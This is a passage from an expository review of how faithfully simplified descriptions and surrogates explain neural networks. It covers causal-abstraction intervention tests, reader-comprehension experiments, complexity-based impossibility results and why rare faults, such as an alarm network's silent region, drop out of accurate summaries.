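One successful swap is weak evidence, because if that place held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. If the first input were 4, 5, 9, the output would be 12 under the original hypothesis and 15 under the alternative. The abstraction holds only if the outputs match its predictions for every pair of inputs.

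Geiger and colleagues expected no real network to pass such a strict test, so they measured how widely each hypothesis held. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hypothesis was that the network works out how the two object phrases are related and then uses that result for its answer. The researchers took 1,000 examples and tried the swap on all million ordered pairs. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other, because the abstraction holds without exception on such a set. They found substantial sets for almost every intermediate step they tried in BERT, a transformer that answered 88% of test questions correctly. The sets were much smaller for a recurrent network that answered 46% correctly.

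Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron in the alarm network holds "pressure is LOW", when it actually holds the decision to sound the alarm. If an engineer copies the neuron's value from a reading in the faulty region into a run at pressure 8, the hypothesis predicts an alarm, but none sounds. The largest consistent set would be the 99.9% of readings outside the faulty region, and the remaining readings would show the engineer where the fault is. But Geiger and colleagues used only examples that the network had answered correctly. This rule would exclude the faulty readings, and the hypothesis would hold on 100% of the rest. The rule conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to leave correct answers out of the evaluation.

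Later work usually reports *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that produce the predicted result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. Like fidelity, it is an average, so it can hide differences between inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the model that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps within a group nearly always worked, but swaps between groups often failed.

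One would expect this pattern if the place held only C. A swap would then fail only when the two inputs differ on "A and B" and the copied C is false. With each statement true half the time, that happens in 19% of swaps, so accuracy would be 81%, close to the observed figure. The researchers added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate step and found a place elsewhere in the model that held it almost perfectly.

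Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for this kind of result, a statement of where an explanation is faithful rather than a single verdict on all of it. But the method is too coarse to detect very rare faults. Li and colleagues keep only correctly answered inputs, and they accept a group if 98% of its pairs are consistent. In the alarm example, about 0.2% of pairs would fail even if the faulty readings were included, so the method would count the whole chart as one well-explained group.

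### Approximate abstraction and empty abstraction

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) define a measure of how far a simple causal model departs from a detailed one. They compare two results. The first comes from running the detailed model and translating its result into the simple model's categories. The second comes from translating the starting conditions first and then running the simple model. The error is the largest distance between the two results across all permitted interventions and background conditions.

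When the probabilities of the background conditions are known, Beckers and colleagues offer two alternative measures, the expected distance and the probability that the distance exceeds a limit. They note that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F does not consider making one corner extremely hot and the rest freezing. Excluding rare cases is sensible for a room, but in the alarm network the rare case is an emergency in which no alarm sounds.

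A small error can also mean that the abstraction is uninformative. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, consider two simplified versions of a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer. One has an error of 0.385, where 0 is perfect consistency. The other has only one possible state, so it cannot make a wrong prediction and its error is 0. They therefore also measure information loss by translating the simple model's predictions back into detailed outcomes and comparing them with the detailed model's own predictions. The translation spreads probability evenly over all the outcomes in a category, so it does not recover the detail lost when those outcomes were merged.

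### The dispute over intervention tests

An intervention test needs a rule for translating the network's internal numbers into the steps of the hypothesis. Most researchers allow only linear rules. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that, without such a limit, any network can pass the test for any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. A flexible enough rule can then identify the input from the state and supply the value the algorithm would have at that step, so the network can pass because of computation done by the rule.

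Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not work out from a sentence which of two people receives something, yet the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time. A perfect score therefore means little unless the same kind of rule scores much lower on an untrained network. The researchers also found that the rule needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that training brings a network closer to the algorithm. The proof does not apply to linear rules, but these can miss information that a network stores in another form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the rules should be.

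Measuring the lost detail without interventions would be worse. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines networks that process images of handwritten digits and might base their output on the digit's size, the colour of its ink or some combination. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind cannot show which of these a network uses. The intended abstraction gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the interventions tested. The paper also proves that, however much ordinary observation is done, for any abstraction there is some network that fits all the observations but differs from the abstraction's predictions on at least 36% of these interventions.

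The paper's remedy is to start with 64 candidate abstractions and use interventions to eliminate those that fail. Those that remain predict the network's output on every intervention of the permitted kind, if the network's actual abstraction was among the 64.

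## What makes a description comprehensible, and does it help people catch errors?

A fidelity score measures how closely a description matches a network, but not how easily a person can understand it. Designers who want a readable description usually measure its size, such as the number of rules or questions or the depth of its tree, which a program can do without human readers. But these measures can rank two descriptions differently even when both give the same output on every input, as with these two exact trees for the alarm network.

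| | Splits on pressure first | Splits on temperature first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the whole tree | 4 | 5 |
| Questions on the longest path | 4 | 3 |
| Average questions per reading | 1.74 | 2.05 |

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that a decision tree with 5 nodes is easier to read than one with 5,000. Designers still have to test people to find out whether to aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths.

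### Tests on readers

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that it is useful to think of understanding as a set of abilities. A test then measures what people can do with a description. Lage and colleagues used three tasks, which for the alarm network might look like this:

- *Simulation:* the pressure is 6.5 and the temperature is 80. What will the network do?
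- *Verification:* the network is silent at that reading. Does this agree with the description?
- *Counterfactual reasoning:* would your answer change if the pressure were 7.5?

The researchers wrote sets of rules by hand that recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes over any answer. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Some introduced new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in several rules. The researchers either gave each concept a name and defined it once, or spelled it out wherever it occurred. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to reach a correct answer.

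| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Counting rules therefore doesn't measure what slowed people down most. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong.

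The result for named concepts raises a concern about qualitative descriptions, because LOW is a named concept and readers have to remember that it means a pressure below 7. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and they leave open whether familiar names would work better. An experiment they cite, by Schmid, Muggleton and colleagues (2016), suggests they would, because intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a program's output faster.

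None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they think people therefore took longer when a rule was difficult instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, people under time pressure made many more mistakes. For someone who reads without a deadline, a longer description may do little harm. Based on these figures, a line for the alarm network's exception would take about a second to read, although the experiments did not vary the number of conditions in a rule.

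These tests measured how well people could use the rules. The rules did not come from a network, and they alone determined the correct answers. In such a test, a reader of "alarm if pressure is LOW" could score 100% without learning that the network gives no alarm in the faulty region. Lage and colleagues left the question of whether readers can find errors to future work.

The form of a description matters as well as its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared several forms on a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other forms. A decision table lists the output for every combination of categories. For the alarm network it would have eight cells:

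| | Pressure below 6.0 | 6.0 to 6.2 | 6.2 to 7 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature up to 95 | alarm | alarm | alarm | silence |
| Temperature above 95 | alarm | silence | alarm | silence |

This table has more entries than either tree has leaves, yet the faulty cell is easy to spot. Tables are not best for every task, though. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Another study they cite, by Kulesza and colleagues, varied how truthful and how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were. People needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of the system, which is a reason not to make a description as short as possible.

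### Apartment prices and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested directly whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. One version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

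Another version used eight features. Some people saw the formula behind the predictions, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

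After ten practice apartments, each person in the first experiment worked through twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The first ten of these apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it didn't account for that mismatch. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million although it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The same model prices it at $1,516,000, but would price it at $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

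On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. This mattered because users would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's prices unchanged.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the real apartment, the estimates of people who saw the formula were not significantly closer to the model's price, but they were further from the true price. People who had no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

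The later experiments looked for the cause.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people who saw a formula correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half saw a warning | yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

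The third experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds, using

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $600,000 to $800,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the prediction. Neither a short formula nor the label "human expert" changed this weight significantly.

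Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who could see the formula were good at guessing the model's inflated price, and making that guess may have raised their own estimate. Or the numbers in the formula may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the effect remained, so guessing cannot be the whole cause. The warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates, and those who saw the formula then did about as well as the others, which supports the second explanation.

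This is strong evidence that a transparent model does not automatically help people catch errors. The design was careful, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the effect appeared in three of four experiments. But the participants were members of the public estimating prices from one kind of model, and engineers checking an alarm might behave differently. The formula on the screen was also the complete model, so it gave people everything they needed to spot the mistake, whereas a surrogate may leave some of that information out.

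The same formula did help the researchers, who saw that it overpriced extra bathrooms and used this to invent the misleading apartments. They were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were judging apartments one at a time. A description might therefore help an engineer looking for faults but not an operator who has to judge the next reading.

### Explanations that help or harm

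A harder test is whether people do a task better after studying what a machine has learned. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, applies this test to rules for simple games. It calls an explanation beneficial if people's performance improves and harmful if it gets worse. The researchers hypothesize that learned rules do harm when they are complex and hard to carry out in one's head. They call the limits within which rules can help a *cognitive window*. The apartment experiments fit this idea, since people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices in the first two experiments. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted that pattern and noticed it only afterwards.

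Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people can already do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the second, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information that they lacked. The reanalysis concludes that the explanations' failure to help in the second experiment was predictable before it was run.

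Overall scores like these barely measure whether people catch rare errors. If a network is wrong on 1 case in 1,000, an explanation that helped people catch every such error would raise their accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone who judged 12 random cases would have about a 1% chance of seeing an error. Experimenters therefore have to plant errors, which means they are no longer rare for the participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their first experiment, where two of the twelve test apartments were unusual. An operator who has watched an alarm work correctly a thousand times may be less alert than someone in a short experiment.

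A reader's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with fake reviews, adds that users may find an explanation opaque or arbitrary even when it follows the model's inner workings.

### Useful falsehoods

A surrogate that leaves out a fault is false as a statement about every input. Defenders of such surrogates reply that science depends on useful falsehoods. Physicists explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, with a model in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this kind of comparison against Rudin's charge that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". Sullivan argues that scientists have not traditionally demanded strict truth and often introduce *idealisations*,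 or intentional distortions. On this view, a person can understand a network well enough without a description that matches it perfectly or computes its output in the same way.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares small trees and rule lists with the toy models of science, which are extremely simple models that still help people understand something about a complex subject. But he denies that such surrogates are idealisations of either standard kind. Scientists use *Galilean* idealisations to make a calculation manageable and hope to restore the detail later. A surrogate with all its detail restored would just be the network again. *Aristotelian* idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Many surrogates can fit equally well, so Páez argues that no one can claim that any of them has isolated those factors.

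Páez's argument that a surrogate has no known ground truth to match is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can run the network on any input where two surrogates disagree and see which one matches its output. Two of his three main examples, a list of rules for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, are also rival models rather than surrogates, since their makers fitted them to data. Only the third, a decision tree for diabetes risk, came from an opaque model. In a test, people who used this tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules.

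Páez judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. It must approximate the original model "to a reasonable degree", and user tests must show that people understand it. A surrogate that meets both conditions may be enough for a patient who wants to know how to lower a predicted risk of diabetes. Páez believes that safety examiners would benefit too, but he discusses in detail only developers and the people a decision affects. The description "Alarm if pressure is LOW" would probably meet both conditions, but an examiner who relied on it would approve the faulty alarm.

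One objection to the comparison with science is that the reader of a surrogate usually doesn't know what it leaves out or where it will fail. A physicist who treats molecules as points knows that real molecules take up space, and can expect the model to fail when a gas is strongly compressed. A fidelity of 99.9% measures how often a surrogate fails but doesn't identify the cases in which it does.

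The strength of this objection depends on who knew about the omission. An engineer who finds the alarm's faulty region and leaves it out of a summary for new staff is making an intentional distortion, and can tell anyone who needs to know. A tree-fitting program with 10 silent readings among 7,000 at LOW pressure also has the relevant information, although its printed rule leaves it out. Its user could print those 10 readings next to the rule, which would greatly weaken the objection.

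If no sample fell in the faulty region, nobody knew that anything was missing. By Sullivan's definition, the summary is then not an idealisation, because nobody intended the distortion. Defenders can answer that physicists used Newton's mechanics for two centuries before they learned that it fails at speeds close to that of light. But its errors grow gradually with speed, so precise measurements at lower speeds can give some warning. The alarm works perfectly right up to the edge of the faulty region, so tests outside that region give no warning.

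In *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), Sullivan argues that the machine-learning models scientists use are themselves highly idealised toy models. If so, someone who uses a surrogate of such a model to learn about the world needs to know what both the surrogate and the model leave out.

The apartment experiments offer some evidence that readers can use such knowledge. The warning in the fourth experiment improved people's estimates, but it appeared next to the particular apartments it applied to, which made it far more specific than a fidelity score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases automatically. They did not need one in their experiment because they had chosen the unusual apartments themselves.

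## Must a simpler description be wrong somewhere?

Adding a condition to a description can usually remove an error, but it makes the description longer. Whether a short description has to contain errors depends on the length of the shortest exact one. For a function, this length is called the *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that gives the function's output for every input.

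Switching from one programming language to another changes the length by at most a fixed amount. A program written in one language can run in the other with a translator in front of it, and the same translator works for every program.

For the alarm network, with p for pressure and t for temperature, the summary "alarm if pressure is LOW" becomes "p<7", which has 3 characters. The exact version, "p<7 and not(6<=p<=6.2 and t>95)", has 31.

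### The complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a description differs from a model on at least one input if its complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant. Let K(f) be the complexity of the model *f*, and K(g) that of the description *g*. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that *g* gives the same output as *f* on every input.
2. The shortest program for *g* is then also a program for *f*.
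3. The shortest program for *f* cannot be longer than this one, so K(f) is at most K(g).
4. This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller than K(f).

The theorem is that no description shorter than the shortest exact one is exact, which is true almost by definition. It applies to any tree, rule, formula or English sentence that a program can carry out.

But the shortest exact description may be far smaller than the network. Rao notes that writing out the weights gives an upper limit on a network's complexity. The table compares the sizes of three descriptions of the alarm network, counting 8 bits per character and 32 bits per weight.

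| Description | Bits | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| "p<7" | 24 | no |
| "p<7" with the exception | 248 | yes |
| All 4,417 weights and constants | 141,344 | yes |

The second description is about 570 times shorter than the third and still exact. It is this short because it covers only whether the alarm sounds. The network first computes a number between 0 and 1, and describing that number exactly might require most of the weights. For the same reason, the exact trees that RENTT builds from small networks can be very large.

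The theorem also reveals little about the size of the error. Rao derives a lower limit on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest amount by which two outputs can differ. For an alarm this is 1, the largest error possible. For a risk score in whole percentage points it is one point, and for a score that can take any value it is zero. The limit stays the same however short the description becomes.

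The theorem also does not show where the error lies. The one guaranteed disagreement could occur during an emergency or at a reading that the plant can never produce. An engineer could not use the theorem to prove a particular description wrong, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. The engineer could prove it wrong without the theorem by finding one reading where the description fails.

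### When the average error is zero

Rao claims that any description shorter than the shortest exact one must also have an average error above zero. The claim fails if the inputs on which the description and the model differ have probability zero. For example, suppose the temperature in the plant never exceeds 95 degrees. "Alarm if pressure is LOW" differs from the network in the faulty region, but no reading falls there, so its average error is zero.

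The proof addresses this case by replacing the model with a second function that has the same outputs on every input that can occur and simple outputs elsewhere. For the alarm, this function is "p<7". According to the proof, adding corrections for the remaining outputs to this function's short program would give a program for the model shorter than the shortest one. But the corrections also add length. For the alarm, they add the 28 characters of the exception, which brings the program from 3 characters to 31, so there is no contradiction.

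The claim can fail even if the probability is spread over every possible reading. Suppose the network failed only at a pressure of exactly 6.1. If pressure varies continuously, the chance of that reading is zero. A description that is too short to be exact can therefore have a fidelity of 100% on the readings a plant produces. The result for worst-case error still holds in both examples.

### Descriptions with more inputs

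A description can become much longer as the number of input variables grows. Rao shows how this happens for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between input points. One way to describe such a function is to divide each variable's range into equal steps, which cuts the input space into cells, and list the output at the centre of each cell. With ten steps per variable, the list has 100 entries for two variables and ten billion for ten.

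Adding inputs also makes each cell less accurate, because its corners lie further from its centre. If every scale runs from 0 to 1 and L is 1, ten steps per input keep the error within about 0.07 for two inputs and about 0.16 for ten. Reaching 0.07 with ten inputs takes 23 steps per input, or about 41 trillion cells.

These counts are upper limits on the number of entries a description needs. A function that ignored eight of its ten inputs, for example, would need only 100 cells. Rao gives a lower limit to confirm that exponential growth is unavoidable, but solving it for the length of the description gives a number of bits that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Even this limit cannot hold for every gradual function, because a function with a constant output has a short exact description however many inputs it has.

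A different counting argument does show exponential growth for the hardest functions. Each of the ten billion cells can contain either a small peak or a small dip, 0.05 high or deep when L is 1. N cells allow 2ᴺ different functions, and a description whose error is below 0.05 everywhere can fit only one of them. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *k* bits, so some of these functions must need at least ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, to describe.

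A small network cannot be one of these hardest functions. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,929 weights and constants, which describe it exactly in 157,728 bits.

Rao also considers functions with no pattern, where a coin toss decides each of the 2ⁿ outputs for *n* yes-or-no inputs. Rao claims that, for almost every such function, any description shorter than the full table by a little more than *n* bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because a description could list 60% of the outputs and give the more common answer for the rest, which would make it wrong on at most 20% of the inputs. The calculation in the proof supports the claim only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length.

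Real inputs rarely fill the input space, which makes short descriptions easier to find. Rao describes data with 1,000 input variables whose points lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. If the points lie exactly on the surface, the number of cells grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. This saving applies to the average error on the surface, so the description can still be wrong about any input off it.

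### Performance and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that, if a task is complex enough, no design can produce an AI system that performs well and also has a short, exact explanation. Their result covers systems that choose outputs at random, such as language models. They measure performance by *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the probability that the system gives to the correct output. A system that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log perplexity of 3 bits.

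They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every output, as precisely as anyone wants. Their inequality is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

E is the average over the task, X is the input and Y is the correct output. Q is the probability the system gives to Y, and ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on X. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that turns X into Y. The constant *c* does not depend on the system or the task. Apart from the small terms, the log perplexity and the explanation's length must therefore add up to at least the complexity of the task.

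The proof builds a program out of the explanation. A standard code gives every output a codeword whose length is its log perplexity plus at most 4 bits. A fixed decoder uses the explanation's probabilities to turn the codeword back into the correct output. The decoder, explanation and codeword together form a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

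Suppose a system, given a person's name, always returns the right phone number from a directory of a million random ten-digit numbers, so its log perplexity is zero. No short program can compute the numbers from the names, so an exact description of the whole system has to contain them all, which takes about 33 million bits.

The inequality sets a much lower minimum when it is applied to one request at a time. A single number takes about 33 bits, so the explanation of one answer needs about 33 bits, minus the small terms. The figure of 33 million bits comes only from treating the whole directory as a single output. An output's complexity never exceeds its length by more than a fixed amount, so the inequality requires at most about a page of explanation for a chatbot's one-page answer, and none for an alarm whose output is a single bit.

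### Consequences for governance

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, since people rarely want to give up any of the other three. In their view, those who govern AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete, and researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

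This advice assumes, among other things, that the task is complex. If the correct output is just a copy of the input, a perfect system and a short, exact explanation of it both exist. Suzuki and Wang say that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a task such as writing text. They hypothesize that no short program can do the task, and point out that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived.

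They also assume that a readable explanation must be short. A language model with 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Nobody could read a printout of the weights, but this does not prove that the shortest exact description is also too long, since the alarm network's printout was 570 times longer than an exact rule.

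The inequality covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work. One of their examples shows that allowing a slight error can make a description much shorter. They start with a simple probability distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that takes a great many bits to name. An exact description of the altered distribution has to identify that output. A description that ignores the change can be shorter by any number of bits, yet its average performance can be worse by an arbitrarily small amount. The exception in the alarm rule is similar, since it accounts for 28 of the 31 characters but only 0.1% of the readings.

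The inequality also does not account for computing time. A program could be short enough to read but take so long to run that nobody could use it to predict the system's behaviour.

Rao similarly concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The proof relies on the error growing as models become more complex, but its lower limit on the error is the smallest difference between two outputs, which does not depend on complexity. The proof shows only that for some models nobody could meet a requirement for explanations that are both short and exact. The EU's AI Act, one of Rao's examples, requires "sufficient transparency", which an inexact description might well provide. His advice that regulators state both a maximum length and a maximum error is still sensible.

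### When small trees are enough

Other results show when short descriptions can be very accurate. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, consider a model with yes-or-no outputs and a fixed set of questions that a decision tree may ask. The set must not be too flexible, a condition that simple thresholds and straight cuts both satisfy. They prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

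- For some distributions of inputs, no tree gets as close to the model as one might want.
- Trees can get as close as one wants, but no limit on their depth depends only on the accuracy required.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution of inputs and every level of accuracy.

The proof rules out intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the required accuracy rises. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of a certain depth does better than guessing by a fixed margin. Then, for any finite set of inputs, there is a collection of these trees whose majority vote is right on every input in the set, and the number of trees needed does not depend on the size of the set. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third, and so on, produces a single tree of fixed depth that computes the vote. If the set is a large enough sample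 from a distribution, this tree is guaranteed to be accurate on the whole distribution.

Their main illustration is a model that answers "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside it.

| Inputs | Questions allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | thresholds on one of the two inputs | trees cannot get close |
| Anywhere | any straight line | trees get close, but with no limit on depth |
| None in a narrow ring just outside the circle | any straight line | a fixed depth is enough |

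Straight lines can enclose the circle in a polygon. The closer inputs get to the circle's edge, the more sides the polygon needs. An empty ring limits the number of sides, because a polygon whose edge stays within the ring makes no errors.

The alarm network belongs to the third case if the questions are thresholds on pressure and temperature, because a tree of depth 3 describes it exactly. With the same questions, a network that tests whether pressure + 0.1 × temperature is above 15 belongs to the second case, because a tree can only approximate the slanted boundary with steps. If the questions can include thresholds on that sum, one question is enough. Whether a short description exists therefore depends on the terms it can use as well as on the network.

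For a safety check, this result has two weaknesses. Bressan and colleagues measure error as an average over a distribution, and each distribution may need a different tree. One shallow tree could be accurate on ordinary readings and another in the faulty region, but an engineer who has only the first still knows nothing about the fault. They also prove only that the trees exist, without showing how to find them or how deep they are. A fixed depth of 40 would satisfy the theorem, but few people could read a tree that deep.

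### Describing one neighbourhood at a time

A description can also be simpler if it covers only inputs near a particular case. Suppose a patient's predicted risk changes by at most 2 percentage points per year of age, with everything else fixed. Then "about the same as this patient's risk" is correct to within 5 points for any otherwise identical patient up to two and a half years older or younger.

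Rao proves a general version of this. If an output changes by at most L per unit of distance, its value at one point is correct to within δ at every point within a distance of δ/L. Stating that value takes only a few bits, however many inputs there are. Rao also claims in the theorem that descriptions of larger neighbourhoods are short, but the proof does not establish this. Rao divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions and uses a program that returns the right value for each, but does not count the bits needed to store those values.

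In the alarm network, "silence" exactly describes the faulty region, and "alarm" exactly describes the readings around a pressure of 3. Each description is simpler than any exact account of the whole chart. To cover every reading this way, an engineer would have to say where each description applies, which would mean including the landmarks and the exception again.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin disputes the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. She argues that on tabular data with meaningful columns, readable models often perform as well as opaque ones once the data is properly prepared. She therefore recommends building a readable model from the start for important decisions.

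The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues did slightly better than two less readable methods, which supports her view. *NeuroRule* (2026) adds more recent support, since its rules were more accurate than the network on clinical data unlike the training data. But those rules came from the network, so training an opaque model was still useful.

In Eshbaugh's 2025 experiment on insurance costs, however, the network predicted better than a linear model. But a linear model is a weak baseline, and an additive model with one curve per input might have predicted as well as the network.

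In the metro data from Deé-Lukács and colleagues, also from 2025, the network was right more often, but the tree missed far fewer real faults. The researchers had tuned the tree to raise false alarms rather than miss real faults, so the comparison does not show which kind of model is better in general.

If Rudin is right about most tabular data, Rao's theorem is unaffected, because her claim is about a trade-off with accuracy and the theorem is about a trade-off with fidelity. The rule "Alarm if pressure is LOW" would be a better alarm than the network but still an inexact description of it.

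Rudin accepts that short explanations lose fidelity, and uses this to argue for readable models. Her claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" is too strong, because the 31-character rule describes the alarm network exactly.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality is more relevant to Rudin's claim because it includes performance. If a task's correct outputs are complex, a short model that serves as its own exact explanation must perform worse. Rudin's position is therefore an empirical claim that many tabular tasks are simple enough to escape this limit. If she is right, a hospital choosing a new model can avoid the loss of fidelity altogether. Her advice is less useful to an inspector who must assess an opaque network that is already installed.

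## How do rare, dangerous errors drop out of an accurate description?

The alarm network has a short, exact description, yet most of the methods in the earlier sections can return "alarm if pressure is LOW" instead. They can lose the faulty region because it contains no samples, because other samples outnumber those in it, because the categories are too wide to show it, or because a rule for it would add more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies. None of these causes requires bad intent, though people can also make a description misleading on purpose.

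### No sample falls in the faulty region

The faulty region fills one thousandth of the chart, so a reading drawn at random misses it with probability 0.999. The chance that 1,000 independent readings all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Cutting this chance to 5% takes about 3,000 readings, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

| Share of inputs in the faulty region | Chance that 1,000 readings all miss it | Readings needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
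|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

A single reading in the region may not be enough to produce a rule. If a tree-fitting program requires at least five readings in every leaf, the engineer needs about 9,150 random readings for a 95% chance that at least five fall in the region.

The same arithmetic shows how much a series of tests without a failure proves. If a network fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

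(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon still cannot rule out a 3% risk of it.

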